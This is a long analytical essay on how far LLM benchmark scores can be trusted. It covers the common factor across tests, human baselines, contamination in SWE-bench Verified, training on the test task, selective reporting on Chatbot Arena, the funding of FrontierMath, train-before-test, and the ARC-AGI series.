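Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested one of these explanations, model size. The average correlation between 19 reasoning and language tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but most of it remains. The rest could reflect a general ability or other factors not captured by parameter count, such as the quality of the training data.

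The part of the correlation among test scores that model size explains is also ambiguous. A larger model may be more able because it is larger, just as an older child knows more words because they have had longer to learn them. Removing the effect of size could therefore remove some of the ability researchers want to measure. We can't tell from the correlations whether it does.

The number of factors also depends on the analysis. When Kearns used the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. After a rescaling that stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, the largest factor explained only 41% and the second almost as much, whether or not the analysis included model size. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 90% of the variance, but it used just 19 models and five benchmarks. The same study found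 almost no correlation (0.04) between MMLU-Pro and the programming test HumanEval, which is hard to reconcile with one dominant ability. However, that correlation may come from very few models, so it is weak evidence either way.

Nearly all these benchmarks consist of questions with definite answers that a computer can easily mark, so the correlations between their scores may reflect something specific to such questions. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds that a correct answer doesn't show how a program reached it. A program can solve a puzzle meant to require common sense by exploiting statistical patterns in the wording. If many tests contain such patterns, a program good at exploiting them will do well on all of those tests.

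### Different labels, same ranking

A strong common factor also makes it harder to tell which ability a benchmark measures. If tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge rank models in the same order, a high score on a reasoning test is not evidence of reasoning in particular. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats this as a limitation of current tests, having found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

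In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, and grouped the rest by the ability their makers claimed to measure. Two tests of the same ability should agree with each other, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than with tests of different abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

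Tests of reasoning and knowledge passed the first check but failed the second, because tests with different labels correlated about as strongly as tests with the same label. Desai and colleagues then estimated each model's ability from its answers to some questions and used the estimate to predict its answers to the others. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one shared ability with predictions based on a separate ability for each benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct in these data, separate estimates should have predicted answers much better. They improved predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was slightly larger, at 0.016, when both benchmarks tested reasoning.

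The method can detect a difference where one exists. Some safety benchmarks measure whether models refuse dangerous requests, and others measure whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that do well on the first kind tend to do badly on the second, and here separate estimates improved the predictions by 0.062.

BBQ, a test of social bias, may partly measure reading comprehension. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be bad at noticing that information is missing. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. They also say that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. A company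 could therefore appear to reduce its model's bias just by improving the model's reading comprehension.

The way a test is marked mattered too. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice tests, free-answer tests marked against a key, and free-answer tests graded by another language model. A shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label did.

Their results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. They didn't first remove the general trend of larger models scoring higher, so two separate abilities that both improved with size would look like one, much as shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children. Weak agreement among safety tests is also ambiguous, since "bias" may cover several things that needn't be correlated. But no one can conclude from these scores that a model reasons well, as opposed to knowing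 a lot.

### What makes a comparison with people fair?

People often interpret a model's score by comparing it with a human score. Only 32.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave a human baseline, and a baseline can be misleading if readers don't know how the researchers obtained it. For example, a model that scored 60% on MMLU would be far above human level if the baseline came from crowd workers, but far below it if the baseline came from experts.

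*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what a report should disclose about its human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. The report should specify each expert's field, because a virologist may be a novice in organic chemistry. It should also describe the conditions of the human test and any important differences from the AI test. A report without a human baseline should explain why and include another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

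The number of participants matters because people's scores vary. Suppose twelve biologists average 65% on a test, with individual scores typically about 15 points from that average. The average for biologists in general could easily be nine points higher or lower, so a model that scored 70% would not clearly have beaten them. An expert baseline can also be a composite of expertise in many fields. No single test-taker is likely to match MMLU's composite expert in law, medicine and mathematics alike.

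Time, tools and incentives can change a person's score even when their ability stays the same. Crowd workers paid a fixed fee per question have reason to hurry, but a bonus for correct answers gives them reason to check their work. A person who isn't allowed to use a calculator is at a disadvantage against a model that can run code.

The right conditions for comparing a model with people depend on the claim being tested, and they need not always be identical for both. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has memorised more medicine than doctors should deny reference books to both. If the claim is that the model could do a doctor's job, the doctors should have the books, colleagues and time they would have at work. A strict time limit would make little sense in that comparison, since a model can write an answer in seconds and the patient may not need a fast answer.

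Even a fair comparison of test scores may mislead about the abilities of people and AI models. Examiners can test a medical student on a small part of medicine because people who know that part usually have other skills too, such as noticing that a patient looks frightened or that a question makes no sense. A language model that knows the same material may not have those skills. Wallach and colleagues therefore warn against applying tests designed for people to AI systems without checking their validity again. When a law graduate and a model get the same mark on the bar exam, examiners can infer more about what else the graduate can do, because they have long experience with such graduates.

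## Can scores be trusted when developers train and compete on the test?

A law graduate who sees the bar exam in advance can pass it without knowing much law. Developers can give an AI model a similar advantage in four ways, some of which break no rule. The first is contamination, where the model's training data includes the test's questions or answers. The second is training on the test task, where the model practises on similar material and gets better at that kind of question without seeing the real ones. Third, a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, so the published score reflects luck as well as quality. Fourth, a developer with privileged access to a test can use the questions to guide its work, even if it never trains a model on them.

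These problems need different remedies. For example, removing leaked questions from the training data does not stop a developer from testing 27 versions of a model and publishing the highest score.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Each task in the programming benchmark SWE-bench comes from a bug that someone has already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Automatic tests, which the model doesn't see, check that the bug is gone and everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon began quoting their models' scores on it at release.

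In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

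The most common fault, in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required details the bug report never mentioned. One test checks for a function called `get_annotation`, so a programmer who fixes the bug correctly but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for extra features, for example because the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the task described only one.

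By these figures, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. If those can't be solved from their descriptions alone and all the others are sound, a model with no prior knowledge of the answers could score at most about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points. One of them, a task on the Django software, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the remark that this parameter was probably added around Django 4.1.

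Contamination therefore helps a model more when the tests are faulty. A model that has seen the original repair can supply an arbitrary name that a model relying on reasoning has little chance of guessing.

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks. One bug report described a login function that searched the database even when there was no username. The obvious repair is to stop if the username is missing, but the actual repair also stops if the password is missing. GPT-5.2 produced both conditions from a fragment of the report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the repair for a task when given only its identification number.

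This is good evidence that some of the tasks were in all three models' training data. But OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so we don't know how many of the 500 tasks leaked or how much the leaks raised any model's score. The 31 near-impossible tasks give only a rough estimate, because GPT-5.2 may have got some of the missing names right by following a project's conventions, and contamination may also have helped it with tasks that had no faults. OpenAI now recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder leaks and no model reproduced a complete repair.

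### Practising for the test

Training a model on questions similar to those in a test is harder to object to than training it on leaked answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, which is different from answering exam questions, so developers have good reason to train for the latter. Some mix questions and answers into the early training data. Others try several mixtures of text and keep the one that leads to the best benchmark scores, which prepares the model for the tests even if nobody intended it.

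Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practice matters. They tested 56 base models, meaning models that their developers have not yet turned into chatbots, and compared those from before November 2023 with later ones. Around that date, developers' reports began to mention this kind of preparation. Since models also improve with the amount of computation that goes into training, the researchers fitted an equation to separate the two effects:

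$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used to train it, and $r$ is the score it would get by guessing. Models trained with less computation than the threshold $c_e$ score no better than guessing. Above the threshold, accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation at a rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same computation. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

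The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training (fine-tuning), using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. Older models improved a great deal, some from the level of random guessing, while newer ones gained little, as one would expect if the newer models had already had this kind of practice.

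Two further experiments make it less likely that so much extra training might have hidden real differences between models. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models. This created a gap slightly larger than the one between old and new models, so practice alone is enough to produce a gap of that size.

They also changed how they asked the questions. On ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, examiners usually show the model a question without the possible answers and calculate which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead when tested this way. When the researchers listed the four answers with letters, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The questions were the same in both formats, so leaked answers can't easily explain the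 difference. Removing the lettered list from MMLU also eliminated the newer models' lead on that test.

So the newer models led on MMLU mostly because they were better at multiple-choice questions, and there is little sign that they knew more law or medicine. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model that has practised on 600,000 mathematics problems may have learned some mathematics, which should count towards its score on a test of school mathematics.

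The extra training also changed how the models ranked. On GSM8K, they moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. The Qwen 1.5 models had appeared clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the same amount of computation, but after the extra training all three families were almost equally accurate on that basis. The apparent gain in accuracy since November 2023, for a given amount of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

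Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly also depend on practice. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones abruptly do. Older models needed about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training to beat guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed $6 \times 10^{20}$, about a seventeenth as many.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't want to ban such preparation, partly because nobody could enforce a ban. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers let everyone do it, and it became normal.

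### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no fixed questions to leak. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. But a developer can influence its ranking by choosing which of its models' ratings become public.

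Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million of these contests and found that the site let developers test models privately and withdraw the ones they didn't want to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March, and the researchers found no academic laboratory that had tested any. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site.)

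Keeping the best of several ratings raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will happen to get more favourable voters. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. One got 1069 and the other 1052, and four rival models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. They do, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. But a developer who publishes only the higher rating still benefits from that chance difference. With margins of about 20 points either way, as in this test, a developer who submitted 27 identical copies and kept the best rating would gain about 20 points on average.

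The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. The advantage also fades as new votes come in.

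LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that the simulation mixes this luck with real differences between versions. It argues that if a developer tests several different models and releases the one people like best, the leaderboard has worked as intended. That is a fair reply as long as the public gets the model that earned the rating and voters' preferences are a good guide to quality.

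The programmer Simon Willison's *Llama 4* quotes Meta's launch announcement, which gave an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

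The version that people could download ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LMArena. A social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. More votes could not have corrected the original rating, because it was a reasonable measurement of a different version.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

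LMArena responded to the criticism with a plan to label a model's rating provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The label would stay until the released model collected 2,000 new votes. The plan deals with luck but doesn't reveal the unpublished ratings. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every rating and to limit private tests, for example to three versions at a time. Willison points out that the unpublished ratings would also help people judge how well a company is doing, since one good model out of dozens is less impressive than one out of two.

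### When one developer pays for the exam

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, when the previous best was 2.0%. Epoch AI disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but not yet what OpenAI had received in return.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would get only the problems. The contract required Epoch AI to get permission before making OpenAI's involvement public. Epoch AI could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly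 funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians contributed, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that drew attention to the arrangement, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Access could still help OpenAI even if it kept to this agreement. A company might train five versions of a model, test each on the problems and release the one that does best. It could also notice that many solutions involve a particular kind of computation and train its models on its own problems of that kind. No test question would enter the training data in either case, so the kind of questioning that exposed leaks in SWE-bench Verified would not reveal either practice.

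One way to check is to compare an OpenAI model's results on FrontierMath problems whose solutions the company has with its results on problems whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI made this comparison for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* (Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark) and for a later model in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI keeps them back |
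|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Tier 4 scores are much lower in the middle column, where they should be higher if OpenAI had tuned its models to the problems. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the Tiers 1–3 problems that OpenAI had solutions for, but the difference was not statistically significant.

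The check is not very sensitive, however. With only 53 problems held back, the difference on Tiers 1–3 would have to reach about 15 points to rule out chance. The comparison also assumes that both groups of problems are equally hard. Both models did more than twice as well on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI couldn't see, so those are probably easier, which could hide a modest benefit from access to the others. Testing models from companies without access to either group would show how much easier the held-back problems are.

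We can't tell from this whether access helped o3, because the set of 50 was not ready when OpenAI announced its result. The documented fault is the late disclosure, and nobody has shown that access inflated a score. Access has not kept OpenAI in the lead. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led a corrected version of the benchmark with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

A developer can also get privileged access without paying for a test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, because their models appeared in so many contests. To test the effect of such data, they trained models on different mixtures of text. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts in the style of the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tests. LMArena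 replied that the result may not carry over to human voters, because a language model judges ArenaHard. The experiment is still a clear case of training on the test task, and companies with more Arena data can do more of this training.

### Do rankings survive when scores don't?

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the study of training on the test task, accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists gaming, overfitting (fitting a model so closely to one test that it does worse on others) and poor transfer to the real world, then writes that "all of this is true". But he argues that researchers mainly learn from a benchmark which model is better, and that these rankings are often reliable even when the scores are not.

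His evidence comes mostly from image recognition. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and more than 15,000 papers have used it. Despite this heavy use, popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other image collections too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web pictures that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the best-known models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

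Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, offers another check. During a contest, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and can keep adjusting their programs to raise them. The organisers decide the final ranking on a separate part, which they use only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

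Test size partly explains why this finding seems to conflict with the Chatbot Arena dispute, where picking the best of many attempts did raise ratings. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would gain about one point by luck. Repeated testing can inflate scores much more on a test with a few hundred questions.

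Rankings can also stay similar despite errors that affect all models alike. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026. All models scored higher, but their ranking changed little, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

This defence covers only part of what people want from benchmarks, because a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a hospital to use. It also depends on the models having the same training data. The image models in these comparisons did, so a better result reflected a better method. Developers of language models now choose their own training data, so a model can rise in one ranking because its training prepared it for that test, without rising in another.

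### Giving every model the same preparation

Since nobody can undo the preparation a model has already had, Hardt and his colleagues propose giving every model the same preparation, a method they call train-before-test. The evaluator fine-tunes each model on a training set for the benchmark before scoring it on the test questions. Models that hadn't practised beforehand catch up with those that had, because the latter gain little from the extra training.

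Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 models, and compared the resulting rankings with those from ordinary testing. To measure how well two rankings agree, they used Kendall's tau. It looks at every possible pair of models and counts how often the two rankings put them in the same order:

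$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

On this measure of agreement, identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The average between benchmarks was 0.51 under ordinary testing and 0.74 after equal preparation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average disagreed on the order of about one pair of models in four under ordinary testing, and about one in eight after equal preparation. Agreement rose for 95% of the pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, it rose from 0.56 to 0.82.

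These results suggest that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But higher agreement doesn't show which abilities the tests measure, and neither do the correlations between ordinary scores. After equal preparation, a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores, up from 69% before, and it closely followed the amount of computation used to train each model.

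The rankings do match at least one measure that isn't an exam. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted texts from 2025. Predicting text is the skill that language models learn first. Agreement between this measure and the benchmarks rose from 0.47 to 0.73 when every model got the same preparation.

Whether equal preparation is fair depends on what the model is for. Hardt asks whether you would prefer a worse student who prepared more for the exam or a better student who prepared less. A company that plans to train a model on its own documents should choose the better student, since it will supply the preparation itself. Someone who wants to use a chatbot as it is gets whatever preparation the developer gave it, so they should look at the ordinary score.

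Fine-tuning also costs money and requires enough suitable training questions, which may not exist for a test at the edge of human knowledge. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples and models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. An outside examiner needs permission and technical access to fine-tune a commercial model, so the method is hardest to apply to the models that attract the most attention.

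### Why rankings across many tasks are less stable

Combining several tasks into one ranking creates a problem that ImageNet, with its single task, did not have. Hardt compares combining tasks to holding an election in which each task's ranking of the models counts as a vote, and elections can have strange results.

Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks. If the winner of each task gets one point, A leads 2 to 1. Now two weak models, C and D, enter the ranking. Both rank below A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they rank below B and above A. With four models, the leaderboard gives 3 points for first place on a task, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last.

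| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

B now leads A by 7 to 6, although neither model has changed and A still beats B on two tasks out of three. C and D cannot win, but adding them widens A's loss on the third task from one point to three. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models in the same way.

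A different points system wouldn't fully solve this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any method of combining rankings of three or more candidates has at least one of three defects: it lets irrelevant candidates affect the result, it can overrule a unanimous preference, or it always follows the same single voter. On a leaderboard, where the tasks are the voters, the third defect means ignoring every task but one.

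Averaging the raw scores avoids the problem with C and D, because A's accuracy doesn't depend on which other models are tested. But tasks with wider gaps between models then have more effect on the ranking. If A scores 90%, 90% and 50% on the three tasks and B scores 89%, 89% and 60%, B has the higher average even though A does better on two of the tasks. Whether a ten-point lead on one task should outweigh two one-point leads depends on what the tasks are.

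Chatbot Arena's ratings also depend on which models take part. The Bradley–Terry method can compare two models that have never been matched against each other if a chain of shared opponents connects them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. When old models disappear, fewer shared opponents connect them to the new ones, and comparisons between the two groups become less reliable.

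The election problem arises only when tasks rank models differently. If A beats B on all three tasks, it gets more points than B on each of them, however many weak models join. The closer agreement between benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues obtained should also make combined rankings more stable. Any two benchmarks still order about one pair of models in eight differently, and a new entrant could still reverse the order of those pairs in the combined ranking.

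## Which human capacities do fixed tests leave out?

Even a stable ranking reflects only the abilities its tasks test. On a fixed test, every model gets the same questions in the same wording, and only one answer to each is marked correct. This format works well for testing knowledge and calculation, but much worse for testing how quickly a model learns, whether its answers change when a question is reworded, and whether it can judge what is worth doing. It also reveals little about understanding, creativity or social skill.

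Models have largely closed the gap with people in learning unfamiliar games, and they now choose some kinds of experiment more efficiently than experts. The available tests of understanding and social skill are too weak to show how large the gap is in those areas.

### Why a human exam can mislead about a machine

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that an AI system's success on a test made for people does not imply the abilities it would imply in a person. Exams rest on unstated assumptions about the candidate, such as that they haven't memorised thousands of books and much of the internet. People have to reason out many of the answers, so a good mark is evidence that they can reason, but a language model may get the same mark without doing so.

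Exams also rely on the fact that people who have one skill usually have related ones. Models are less even, doing very well on some problems and failing on others that look much the same, a pattern called "jagged intelligence". Riemer and Peter (2026) apply this to law in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, arguing that a model that passes the bar exam can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions but may be unable to counsel a nervous client. They add that for AI the exam measures only performance on the exam itself. This is too strong, because a model's score on one test helps predict its scores on others.

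Mitchell's argument is about what one can infer from a result, so it applies to failures too. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes being puzzled by its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did badly at a set of simple puzzle games. This combination would be very strange in a person, but the model did badly partly because of how the testers had set up its memory.

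### Learning something new from little experience

Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one needed 50 games to reach that level and the other needed 5,000. A chess test would give them the same score. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that two such people are equally skilled but differ in intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently someone acquires new skills, given what they already knew and how much they practiced. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at a fixed task, so a high score on a task the developer prepared for is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense.

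Alongside the paper, Chollet released a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is unique, so memorising old ones shouldn't help. Solving them takes only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and basic geometry.

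*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how the series developed. Version 2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds in version 1. Version 3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

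Version 3 also measures efficiency directly. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and a slower AI system takes $a$, the system's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a system that finishes only the first level, at human speed, gets 1/15 of the marks, or 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall. A system would get the same score if it finished the first level at human speed in about one in thirteen such games and scored nothing else.

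Scores have since risen steeply. The table combines contest results, human scores from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and model scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Version | People | Earlier AI scores | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 97% and 98% | About 20% in the 2020 contest, 53.5% in 2024 | 98.5% |
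| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Testers, taken together, could solve every puzzle | 24% in the 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.5% in March, 7.8% in July | 100%, or 70.3% with the standard setup |

Contest entries, which have to run offline, also improved, and Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25% on version 2 in 2026. As recently as March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* contrasted models' scores of over 90% on many MMLU subjects with scores below 20% on version 2, and concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. The two may well be separate, but the best models now do well on both.

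"Humans can solve 100%" means that somebody solved each task, and the average person would score lower. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, questions whether two successes among nine testers are enough to trust a puzzle. It also notes that testers earned $5 per solved puzzle in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to skip hard ones. On version 3, the baseline for each level is roughly the median among people who finished it. Leaving out those who got stuck sets the baseline above average human performance, which makes the models' results more impressive.

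GPT-6.2 has two scores on version 3 because it was tested with two memory setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other, which the Foundation calls a Provider Adapter, the developer's software also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The standard setup is the same for all companies' models, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on it, 81.2%. But people remember their earlier reasoning as they play, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human test.

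Software that contains strategies for particular games is harder to defend. In one early trial, researchers' custom software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version 3 game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. Much of the skill in the first game evidently came from the researchers.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra was using fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The gap between AI and people on ARC Prize's chosen measure had closed in less than six months.

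It is less clear whether this is human-like efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the score counts only moves made during the game. It leaves out the computation (Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games) and everything the model practised beforehand. The Foundation already believes that such practice weakened versions 1 and 2. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results millions of times. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours, although neither ARC nor the code appeared in the prompt.

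For version 3, the Foundation keeps the scored games private and makes them unlike the public ones. Developers could still train models on many other invented games, though people also come to the test with years of experience playing games. So the results are good evidence that models can master an unfamiliar game in few moves, but they don't show how much experience a model needed first.

### Giving consistent answers

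A test that asks each question in only one wording can't show whether a model would still answer correctly if the question were rephrased. Mitchell describes work by Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the total. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems altered this way.

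Most of Mitchell's examples are old for the field. The Apple result dates from 2025, her example of contamination in programming tests involves GPT-4, and another example is a 2018 network that took a ruler in a photograph as a sign of skin cancer. These examples support her general point about testing, but they can't show how a model from late 2026 would do.

Later evidence also counts against one of the broader claims in Mitchell's June essay. She contrasts people, who actively seek information, with language models, which she describes as passive predictors of the next word, and she writes that AI systems struggle with tasks unlike their training data. Three months later, Astra explored games that came without instructions and finished most levels in fewer moves than the typical tester.

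The complaint about inconsistency has held up better. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models did clearly worse when they had to be right across repeated attempts and related versions of a prompt. But most of that drop came from random slips adding up, so it doesn't show how much rewording alone lowers scores. An examiner could measure this by giving each version to a model many times and comparing the average scores.

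### Judging what is worth doing

In research, and in most skilled jobs, much of the difficulty is deciding which question to work on. Fixed tests leave this out because the examiner has already decided which questions are worth answering. The value of such a decision may also take a long time to appear. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives the example of a clean program and a hasty one that pass the same tests on the day they are written. The difference shows only when someone has to change the code later.

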